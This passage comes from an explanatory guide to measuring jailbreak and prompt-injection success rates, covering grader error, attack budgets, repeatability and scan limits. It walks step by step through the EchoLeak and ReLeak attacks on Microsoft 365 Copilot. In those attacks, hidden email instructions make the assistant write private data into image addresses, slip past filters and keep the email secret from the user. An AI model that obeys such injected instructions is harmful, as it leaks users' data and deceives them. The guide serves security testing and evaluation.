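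The 89% is roughly the chance that at least one of 392 answers is harmful, while the 31% is the chance that a single answer is. Chouldechova and colleagues conclude that the two figures don't show which method is better. They suggest testing 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG produced during its run.

Two attacks given the same number of attempts can still use very different amounts of computing. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG, with its usual settings, needs 256,000 forward passes (single runs of the network) for each request. The paper recommends fixing either the computing budget or the success rate and comparing attacks on the other.

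### Resampling as a baseline

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment with 49 answers at every setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20% at most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 rose steadily as the answers became more random.

Two extreme cases show how this can happen. Suppose a test has ten requests. At a setting with little randomness, two always succeed and eight never do. At a more random setting, each succeeds 20% of the time. With one attempt per request, the average success rate is 20% in both cases. With 49 attempts, it is still 20% in the first case but almost 100% in the second. So the random settings had spread the risk over more requests, which raised the success rate over repeated attempts without making the model much more likely to give a harmful answer on any one try.

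This suggests that a simple baseline for any attack that gets many attempts is sending the plain request just as often. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with 160 requests from an earlier study by Junjie Chu and colleagues. They sent each request to Llama 2 7B 50 times at temperature 2.0, which makes the output very random, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In the earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on this model with about 50 attempts, and most of the others stayed below 60%.

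The comparison is only rough because the two studies used different graders. Answers at such a high temperature may also be partly garbled and of little use to an attacker, and many of the 160 requests weren't clearly harmful. Even so, the result means that anyone who proposes a complicated attack needing 50 attempts should show that it beats sending the plain request 50 times.

### Where the formula fails

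The formula can convert one team's rate to another team's number of attempts if attempts are independent and have equal chances of success. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* includes this caveat with the reverse calculation, p ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR)<sup>1/K</sup>. For the 83% above, the calculation gives a success rate of 3.5% per attempt. Chu and colleagues had measured 31% for a single attempt at the same requests, though with a different grader and settings.

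One reason for such gaps is that some goals are much easier than others. Suppose half of the goals succeed on 2% of attempts and the other half never do. The average is 1%, and the formula gives a success rate of 98% after 392 attempts. The true rate is 50%, because half of the goals never succeed. If chances differ between goals, applying the formula to their average always overstates the success rate for more than one attempt.

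Attempts at the same goal may not be independent either. A model set to always choose the most likely word will normally give the same answer to the same prompt, so repeating the prompt adds nothing. An adaptive attack uses each refusal to adjust its next attempt, which may raise its chance of success, but it may also keep repeating a poor approach.

Best-of-N is an attack that randomly changes letters and capitals in a request until one version works. Measurements of it show how large the error can be. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports the measured rates, which are averages over five models. The bottom row applies the formula to the measured rate for one attempt.

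| Attempts per goal | 1 | 5 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Formula | 9.2% | 38% | 62% | 94% | almost 100% |

A better forecast needs the spread of success rates between goals as well as the average. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, made 100 attempts at each goal and fitted a curve to the number of successes. The fit gives an exponent c, and the predicted rate for a larger number of attempts N is

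1 − (1 − rate at 100) × (100/N)<sup>c</sup>.

If 60% of goals succeed within 100 attempts and the exponent c is 0.4, the predicted success rate for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1<sup>0.4</sup>, or about 84%. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and grader, these predictions were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points. Applying the simple formula to each goal separately was off by 12 points, largely because it predicts that a goal with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed. The fitted exponent applies only to the combination of attack, model, grader and set of goals it was fitted on.

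### Equal numbers of calls

Fair-ASR, a protocol from He and colleagues, gives every attack the same number of calls to the target, so no conversion is needed. Each answer the target generates counts as one call, including refusals and any answers the attack collects while warming up. The attack stops at its first success or when the calls run out. The resulting curve shows the share of goals achieved after each call, from the first to the 100th.

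They chose calls to the target because every black-box attack needs them and anyone can count them, whereas an outsider can't measure how much computation a closed commercial model uses. Repeated hostile requests can also get an attacker's account suspended, which limits the number of calls available.

The team ran 11 attacks on five models and found that the ranking depended on how many calls each attack was allowed. On Llama 3.1 8B, the tree search TAP beat Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls, but after 100 calls Best-of-N led by 96.0% to 91.5%. Reporting only one of these results would have misled readers interested in the other budget. An attacker who expects a ban after five refusals would do better with TAP, while one with many accounts could use Best-of-N, which doesn't need an attacker model.

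Simple attacks generally did well. One fixed template that disguises the request as a programming task succeeded 62% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B with a single call. The best attack overall, ReNeLLM, had an average success rate of 98.7% and needed about four calls per goal, but it made heavy use of its attacker model. To reach 60% on Llama 3.1 8B, it needed one call to the target and about 17 to the attacker model. PAIR, which refines a prompt after each answer, needed 13 calls to the target and seven to the attacker model.

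The target matters as much as the budget. In a separate test with 20 calls and a different grader, TAP succeeded on 50% of goals against GPT-5, and Best-of-N succeeded on 7%.

Fair-ASR is a limited guide to the toolkits. It doesn't yet cover conversations, so it can't rank Crescendo, GOAT or Hydra, and it ignores the length and price of each call. The seven attacks that need an attacker model all used the same small one, and replacing it with another of similar size raised one attack's average from 28% to 49%. The main experiment used one automatic grader, Llama Guard 4, whose false alarms favour attacks that make repeated attempts.

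### Requests that break no rule

Two teams with equal budgets can get different attack success rates because they chose different requests. Chu and colleagues used 160 requests in 16 categories based on AI companies' usage policies. Without any jailbreak, models complied with 31% to 52% of them on the first try, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. Either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests were harmless. One "adult content" request, for example, was for tips on using adult dating apps.

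Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests in the "political activities" category, where the earlier study had reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They checked each request against the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time, which banned political campaigning, including campaign material aimed at particular groups. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for one request, was borderline for seven, and was fine for two.

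The clear violation was a request for advice on targeting undecided voters with AI-generated messages, and Llama 3 refused it. Most of the other requests were questions about whether the model could do something, such as help build a lobbying system. A model that answers "yes" and lists some obvious steps hasn't produced any campaign material, but a grader may count the answer as a successful attack. Both harmless requests were so vague that a model would normally have to ask for details first, as Llama 3 did in at least one case.

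These labels reflect the researchers' own reading of the policy, and another reader might label some of the seven borderline cases differently. Even so, the high success rate in this category is poor evidence that the models were unsafe.

Using the same flawed requests on two models doesn't cancel out the problem. Suppose a test has 60 harmful requests and 40 harmless ones that somebody has mislabelled:

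| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 6 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Complies with harmless requests | 40 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Reported success rate | 46% | 32% |

Model B appears safer, although it complies with twice as many harmful requests. It gets the better score by refusing harmless ones.

Comparisons between categories are even weaker. If a model fails 40% of the tests on crime and 20% of those on hate speech, the crime requests may have been easier to get past the model. Chouldechova and colleagues accept such a comparison if each set of tests reflects what users ask, since the rates then measure how often each problem arises in use.

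### Errors that differ between systems

Graders can also spoil a comparison if their errors differ between the two systems. Let α (alpha) be the true success rate, with one graded answer for each goal. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the grader counts as successes, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unsuccessful attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Successful attacks contribute TPR × α to the measured rate. The unsuccessful ones make up a share 1 − α of all attacks and contribute false alarms, so

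measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on two systems both truly succeed half the time, and the grader is right about 80% of the answers from each. For 1,000 attacks on each system, the error rates that Promptfoo gives for this example work out as follows:

| | System A (TPR 0.76, FPR 0.16) | System B (TPR 0.90, FPR 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 500 | 500 |
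| Successes found | 380 | 450 |
| False alarms | 80 | 150 |
| Measured rate | 46% | 60% |
| Correct verdicts | 800 | 800 |

System B seems much more vulnerable only because the grader raises more false alarms on its answers and misses fewer attacks. Knowing that the grader is "80% accurate" wouldn't reveal this difference in its errors.

In practice, graders' errors seem to depend on which model they are grading. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues found that their graders often mistook one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. In the same study, a rule-based grader gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model grader gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Beyer and colleagues therefore propose that people check about 100 answers by hand for every new attack or defence.

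False alarms also add up over many attempts, as they do in PyRIT's long conversations. If a grader has a false positive rate of 1% and its errors are independent, an attack that never works would seem to succeed on 98% of goals after 392 attempts. A tester who allows many attempts should therefore have a person confirm the answers the grader flags.

### Recovering the true rate

If both error rates are known, the equation can be solved for the true rate:

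α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For System A this gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60, and for System B (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60. Both equal 50%, as they should.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model graders. The tester needs a sample of human-labeled answers to estimate the two error rates, and the confidence interval has to include the uncertainty from that sample. The TPR must also exceed the FPR, since otherwise the grader is no better than guessing.

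When attacks rarely succeed, the correction depends heavily on the false positive rate (FPR). Suppose the measured success rate is 6% and the true positive rate is 0.81. Of 200 attacks that people judged unsuccessful, the grader marked six as successes, an FPR of 3%. The corrected rate is 0.03/0.78, or 3.8%. But with six errors, the 95% interval for the FPR runs from about 1.1% to 6.4%. The low end would give a true success rate of 6.1% and the high end a negative one, so 200 labels aren't enough here to show whether the attack ever works.

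Weak graders also magnify errors in the measured rate. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, the formula divides by 0.10, so an error of one percentage point in the measured rate becomes an error of ten points in the result. If a grader misses most successful attacks, the measured rate can be far too low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) calculates that if a grader finds only about a fifth of the faults, a measured rate of 10% may mean a true rate of 29% to 56%. If the measured rate from such a grader is 0%, no formula can recover the true rate.

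The correction can badly distort a comparison when a tester measures the error rates on one system and uses them for another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions with known answers. The first model was better by 4.8 percentage points. One grader's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. Using separate error rates for each model removed most of this bias, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. The study tested knowledge, but the same arithmetic applies to attack success rates.

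A different mix of cases can have a similar effect even with a single system. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected rates were above 100% because the correction applied error rates from a full set of cases to easier subsets. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within their permitted limits, uses corrected rates only to check how much grader error could matter. That seems the right use for them unless the tester has plenty of labels for each system.

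Testers with few labels may do better to ignore the grader and estimate the success rate from human verdicts on a random sample. When Lee and colleagues compared this estimate with the corrected rate, using data on people's preferences between chatbots, none of the seven graders was accurate enough to make the corrected rate more precise.

### What to report

Promptfoo advises testers to report the number of attempts alongside every success rate, and whether the attack stopped at its first success. They should also report the median and 95th percentile of the number of attempts needed for a success, and the cost per success. Readers need to know how the tester chose the requests, which version of which policy the requests are meant to violate, the target's settings, and the grader and its error rates. If a paper leaves these out, Promptfoo suggests treating its success rate as only a rough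 indication. By that standard, Promptfoo's own table of "ASR increase" for its strategies is also only a rough indication.

The company also recommends running the requests without any attack first. If many already "succeed", the problem is probably in the requests or the grading criteria. The company's example for a customer-service chatbot runs this baseline and then a Best-of-N attack with 25 attempts per goal, and reports both rates.

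Reports of attack success rates should also include small technical choices. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable software versions and system prompts, and got success rates from 71% to 85%. Without a system prompt, the rate was 47%. Beyer and colleagues also ask for confidence intervals, because many tests are small. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 42% to 58%.

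The shop can meet most of these requirements when it compares its chatbot before and after a repair, because it controls both tests. It should use the same goals, attack, number of attempts and grader in both tests. It should also have people check some answers from each version, since a new way of phrasing refusals could change the grader's error rates.

The shop needs none of this if it only wants to find faults, a use of red teaming that Chouldechova and colleagues leave out of their argument. A conversation in which the chatbot promises an improper refund is worth acting on whether it took one attempt or 392 to produce.

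## What a scan says about risk in a deployed product

If a scan gets the shop's chatbot to promise an improper refund, the risk depends on whether the attack works again, whether it works on the live chatbot as well as the scanned copy, whether anyone would try it, and how much harm it would do.

A rough calculation combines these steps. Suppose the attack works on 10% of attempts, the live chatbot behaves like the copy, customers try the attack 200 times a month, and staff catch half of the promises. The shop then pays ten improper refunds a month (200 × 0.1 × 0.5), or $400 if each is for a $40 lamp. Only the 10% comes from the scan. The number of attempts is the least certain figure, because it could be zero until somebody posts the trick online and thousands afterwards.

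### Attacks that work only sometimes

When an attack succeeds once, the tester should send it again, say 20 times. If it works twice in those 20 attempts, the estimated success rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 32%. The fault is still worth fixing, because at a 10% success rate, a customer who can resend the message 20 times has an 88% chance of at least one success.

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied how consistently jailbreaks succeed when repeated. They ran four attacks (Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo) on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and graded the answers with two versions of Llama Guard 3. Requiring ten "harmful" evaluations in a row, instead of one, lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they tried. PAIR's success rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%.

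The experiment suggests that the drop came from the grader rather than from variation in the target's answers. The drop disappeared when the team set the grader's temperature to 0, so that identical answers always got the same verdict. Under the ten-evaluation rule, Crescendo scored 86% with the grader at temperature 0 and 32% at temperature 1.

This doesn't show that the targets were consistent. The paper describes its procedure in two ways. In one, the grader rereads a stored answer, and in the other, the target writes a new one. If the answers were stored, a grader without randomness would repeat its verdict even if the target would have answered differently the next time. The sample size is also unclear, since the main text mentions ten prompts and the appendix 1,000. The rates quoted here are all even numbers, which would fit ten prompts with five runs each. In that case, a single changed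 verdict would move a rate by two percentage points.

Testers can separate the grader's variation from the target's by grading each stored answer several times and then, separately, sending the attack again. They can't always remove the target's variation, even by setting the temperature to 0. When Monteuuis and colleagues sent harmless questions to two commercial models at that setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical answers 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only 58.5% of the time.

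In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied a public competition in hiding instructions for AI agents. They reran successful attacks on the same models. Many failed the second time, although at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

Requiring an attack to succeed ten times out of ten is also too strict a standard for a shop. An attack that works nine times in ten can still do harm, but it would meet that standard only about 35% of the time (0.9<sup>10</sup>).

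### The copy and the live product

Testers often scan a copy of an application so that a successful attack doesn't expose real customers. The copy can differ from the live chatbot in at least six ways:

| What differs | Tested copy | Live chatbot | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | last month's text | a new line allows "goodwill" refunds | the scan misses promises that the new line encourages |
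| Filters | off | on | the scan reports attacks that a filter would stop |
| Permissions | can look up orders | can also pay refunds | a bad promise looks cheaper than it is |
| Memory | starts empty | keeps notes on each customer | the scan misses instructions planted in an earlier chat |
| Documents | ten invented reviews | 40,000 reviews by strangers | the scan misses instructions hidden in a review |
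| Model version | March | May | the results may be wrong in either direction |

Even two versions of a commercial product can differ in this way. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) describes an attack that worked on the consumer version of Copilot but not on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for companies. The consumer version's safeguard against leaks covered only the first request, so telling Copilot to do everything twice bypassed it. A scan that checked only the first request would have recorded a pass. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* (August 2026) reports another attack, which planted instructions in Copilot's lasting memory. A test that starts every conversation afresh wouldn't reveal it.

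Bullwinkel and colleagues on Microsoft's red team warn that attacks on a bare model may not work on the finished product, and that tests which ignore the product's filters, databases and cloud services will probably miss important faults. One of their operations exploited an application's internal functions, which a test of the model alone would not have included. The team used prompts in less common languages to discover the functions' names, then used an injected instruction to get a script that called them, and ran the script to extract private data.

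An easy precaution is to rerun the successful attacks on the live system from a test account. This screens out attacks that a filter would have stopped, but it can't reveal faults in the live system that were absent from the scanned copy.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails, files and chats. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Security reported to Microsoft that an outsider could make it leak this material by sending an employee an email. The employee didn't have to click on anything. The flaw, EchoLeak, has the official number CVE-2025-32711, and Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how it worked:

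1. The email contained instructions written as if for the employee. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions let it through.
2. The employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question. The email had sections on many common office topics, so Copilot's search was likely to retrieve it.
3. Copilot followed the instructions. It picked out sensitive information and wrote it into the web address of an image in its answer.
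4. A second filter was supposed to remove links to outside sites, but it didn't recognise the format of this one.
5. The browser tried to load the image automatically. It accepted images only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch any other address on request. That request carried the data to the attacker.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the employee had little reason to suspect anything.

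A text-only scan, which sends prompts to the model and reads the replies, could have tested one of these links:

| Link | What a test needs | Text-only scan of the model |
|---|---|---|
| email passes the first filter | the filter | no |
| Copilot retrieves the email | a mailbox and the search function | no |
| model obeys and writes data into an address | the email's text and an invented secret | yes |
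| answer passes the second filter | the filter | no |
| browser sends the data out | the real interface and the approved services | no |

The test for obedience is easy to grade because a string match can detect the invented secret in a web address. A tester with access to the two filters could also check them with text, which would cover three of the five links. Testing the remaining two links requires the whole application.

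A finding from the text-only test would have been correct, but its severity would have been hard to judge. Many models sometimes obey instructions in a document, and the harm depends on whether the data can leave the system. Only someone who knew about the browser and the approved service could have seen that this failure was an emergency.

Testing the whole application also requires a grader that checks more than the reply. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's research agent. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the user's browser and the company's own monitoring might have had no record of it. A web server that the tester controls is a better grader, because the attack has worked if the invented secret arrives there.

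### New ways out in 2026

On December 3, 2026, the same research team, now at Cato Networks, published three more attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, each again began with an email that Microsoft's filter failed to stop, but the data left by a different route. In one, Microsoft's Bing fetched an image address containing the data. In another, Copilot created a document with such an address in it, and Microsoft's own background systems opened the address. The third sent the data from the isolated environment where Copilot runs code. Microsoft fixed the three flaws between September 17 and November 15.

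Rerunning the old EchoLeak email after each update, as Promptfoo's retry strategy does with past failures, would probably not have revealed any of this. The email could fail because Microsoft had closed the route it used to send data out, while other routes stayed open. SearchLeak, an attack that Microsoft fixed earlier in the year, had already sent data out through Bing. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* lists three stages, only one of which was an injected prompt. The other two were faults in how the page displayed an answer and in Bing.

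But ReLeak is also good evidence for automated testing. The Cato team found the flaws with AI agents that wrote malicious prompts and tested them on Copilot itself. A text-only scan therefore misses parts of EchoLeak because it tests the model alone, a limit that an automated attack on the whole product can overcome.

### Attacks that carry over between models

If the shop changes its model, it needs to know which old findings still apply. Two public competitions run by the security company Gray Swan give some evidence on this.

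*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a test in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Instructions hidden in outside material worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests. Some attacks worked elsewhere with only the goal changed. One template succeeded on 58% of the goals with Gemini 1.5 Flash and on 33% with Llama 3.3 70B.

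The follow-up, by Dziemian and colleagues, tested 13 newer models against hidden instructions only. Attackers also had to keep the model's final answer from revealing the attack. Of about 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model.

Attacks that worked on strong models transferred to other models more reliably than attacks that worked on weak ones. The 44 attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that worked on Qwen3 VL succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on the more vulnerable models, but never on Claude Opus 4.5. So if the shop switches to a weaker model, the faults found with the old one will probably remain. A library of attacks collected on weak models is also a poor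 test of a strong model, which may pass easily and still fail against attacks developed for it.

These results are about transfer between models, which is easier to measure than transfer from a test to real use. The workplaces were simulated, and in the second competition attackers could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. A real attacker would have to guess much of this. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper limit for single-message attacks and warn against treating them as measures of real products' security. Measuring how well scans predict incidents would require scanning many products before release and checking whether those with worse results later had more incidents.

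### Effort and harm

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise testers to start with the harm and work backwards to the attacks that could cause it. The same model is much more dangerous when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write stories, even if a scan gives the same attack success rate for both uses.

Attackers also prefer simple methods, so the most sophisticated attack that succeeds in a scan may be the least urgent to fix. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 phishing pages (fake login pages) that had evaded a detector. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as cropping or stretching a company's logo. Hand-written jailbreaks likewise circulate on online forums much more than calculated suffixes like those from GCG.

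A risk assessment has to weigh an attacker's effort against the reward. The EchoLeak team spent about three months working out how Copilot operated, according to Fortune (2025). A low-value target wouldn't justify that much work, but a company's confidential email easily could. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists login codes among the data its attack could steal, and these could give an attacker access to other accounts. Once someone publishes a method, the next attacker can skip most of the work.

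Experts can disagree about harm even when they agree on the facts. Microsoft rated the EchoLeak vulnerability 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

Neither Microsoft nor the researchers know of any customers harmed by EchoLeak. That is reassuring, but a lack of complaints alone would be weak evidence that no one was harmed, because the attack was designed so that victims would not notice it.

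### When every attack fails

Suppose the shop makes 300 attempts and none succeeds. The true success rate p may still be above zero. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean scan would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

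For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the "rule of three". After 300 failed attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%.

If the success rate were 1% per attempt, an attacker who also has 300 attempts would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95%. This matches the 95% limit because, at that rate, 300 attempts all fail only 5% of the time, whoever makes them. A clean scan therefore can't rule out a successful attack by someone who makes as many attempts as the tester. To keep that attacker's chance of success below 5%, the rate would have to be under about 0.017%, and showing this would take about 17,500 attempts without a success.

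The limit is often too low. If the 300 attempts were 60 prompts sent five times each, and each prompt either always works or never does, the scan has only 60 independent attempts and the limit is 3/60, or 5%. The limit also rises if the grader misses some successful attacks. With a grader that detects 80% of successes, 300 clean results give a limit of 3/(300 × 0.8), or 1.25%.

More importantly, the limit applies only to the kinds of attack in the sample. Three hundred typed refund requests don't test how the system handles instructions hidden in a product review. New attack methods can also change the success rate. In the 2026 competition, successes against two of the models rose sharply when participants discovered templates that worked in many scenarios. A scan from the week before could have been accurate for the attacks known at the time.

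A small scan that finds no successful attacks proves little about risk. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 0.5% of attempts, yet participants found successful attacks in 13 of the 37 scenarios. At a 0.5% success rate, 300 independent attempts would all fail 22% of the time.

### OWASP, NIST and EU AI Act labels

Some toolkits sort their results under headings from outside frameworks. Promptfoo has sets of tests for the top-ten list of risks from OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, and for NIST's AI risk framework and the EU AI Act. A result under one of these headings doesn't show that the product complies with the framework, because someone has only assigned certain tests to that heading. OWASP's list and NIST's framework are also voluntary guidance.

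One heading in a scan report can cover very different attacks. "Prompt injection: passed" might refer to 25 messages typed into a chat window, but Ravia also classifies EchoLeak as prompt injection, and argues that the existing categories are too broad to help people build defences.

Assigning headings also takes judgement. Ravia says that EchoLeak touches three of OWASP's headings, while Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, assign its steps to at least five. Part of the difference may come from which edition of the list each used. A label without a year can be ambiguous, because "LLM02" meant insecure output handling in OWASP's 2023 list but means sensitive information disclosure in the 2025 list.

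Many requirements can't be tested by sending prompts. Reddy and Gujral connect Copilot's retrieval of the email to the NIST security control "least privilege", which limits a program to the access it needs. Checking that means examining the program's permissions. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act also requires documentation, record-keeping and human oversight, and a chatbot's replies can't show whether a company has them. The shop's chatbot probably isn't high-risk, so the shop's main duty under the Act is to tell customers they are talking to an AI system.

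Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, argue that presenting red-teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". A row of green labels can easily give the same false reassurance. How much each label shows about risk depends on how many tests it covers, how the attacks reached the product, and which version they targeted.

### Cheap tests before release

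The best argument for scanning is that it finds common faults at little expense before they hurt anyone. If an attack works on 5% of attempts, 100 independent attempts will reveal it 99.4% of the time. Faults were much easier to find in the first Gray Swan competition. With a selection of the attacks that had worked, one attempt per goal succeeded on 20% to 60% of goals, depending on the model, and ten attempts succeeded on nearly all goals for most models. Those models are old, but a company that uses a small or outdated model may be similarly vulnerable.

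Scanning costs little compared with expert work. In the Fujitsu laboratory's test, using a strong language model to grade a whole garak scan added about $5 to the scan's cost, while finding EchoLeak took a team of specialists months. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that PyRIT helped Microsoft find serious faults faster and cover more kinds of risk. They also say that repeated attempts let testers estimate how often a fault occurs.

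Scanning before release also lets developers repair the faults it finds before any customers are exposed to them. More than 10,000 businesses were using Copilot by mid-2024, according to Reddy and Gujral, and Microsoft didn't finish fixing EchoLeak until May 2025, about four months after the researchers reported it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues expect layers of defences to mostly contain prompt injection eventually, as they now do buffer overflows, memory errors that were a major security problem in the early 2000s. But after ReLeak, the Cato researchers wrote that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

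Scans are cheap, so it makes sense for the shop to run one on every new version of the chatbot, but they don't replace slower manual testing. Before launch, someone should also spend a few days attacking the complete system from a test account, including through product reviews and emails, with a server set up to record any leaked data.
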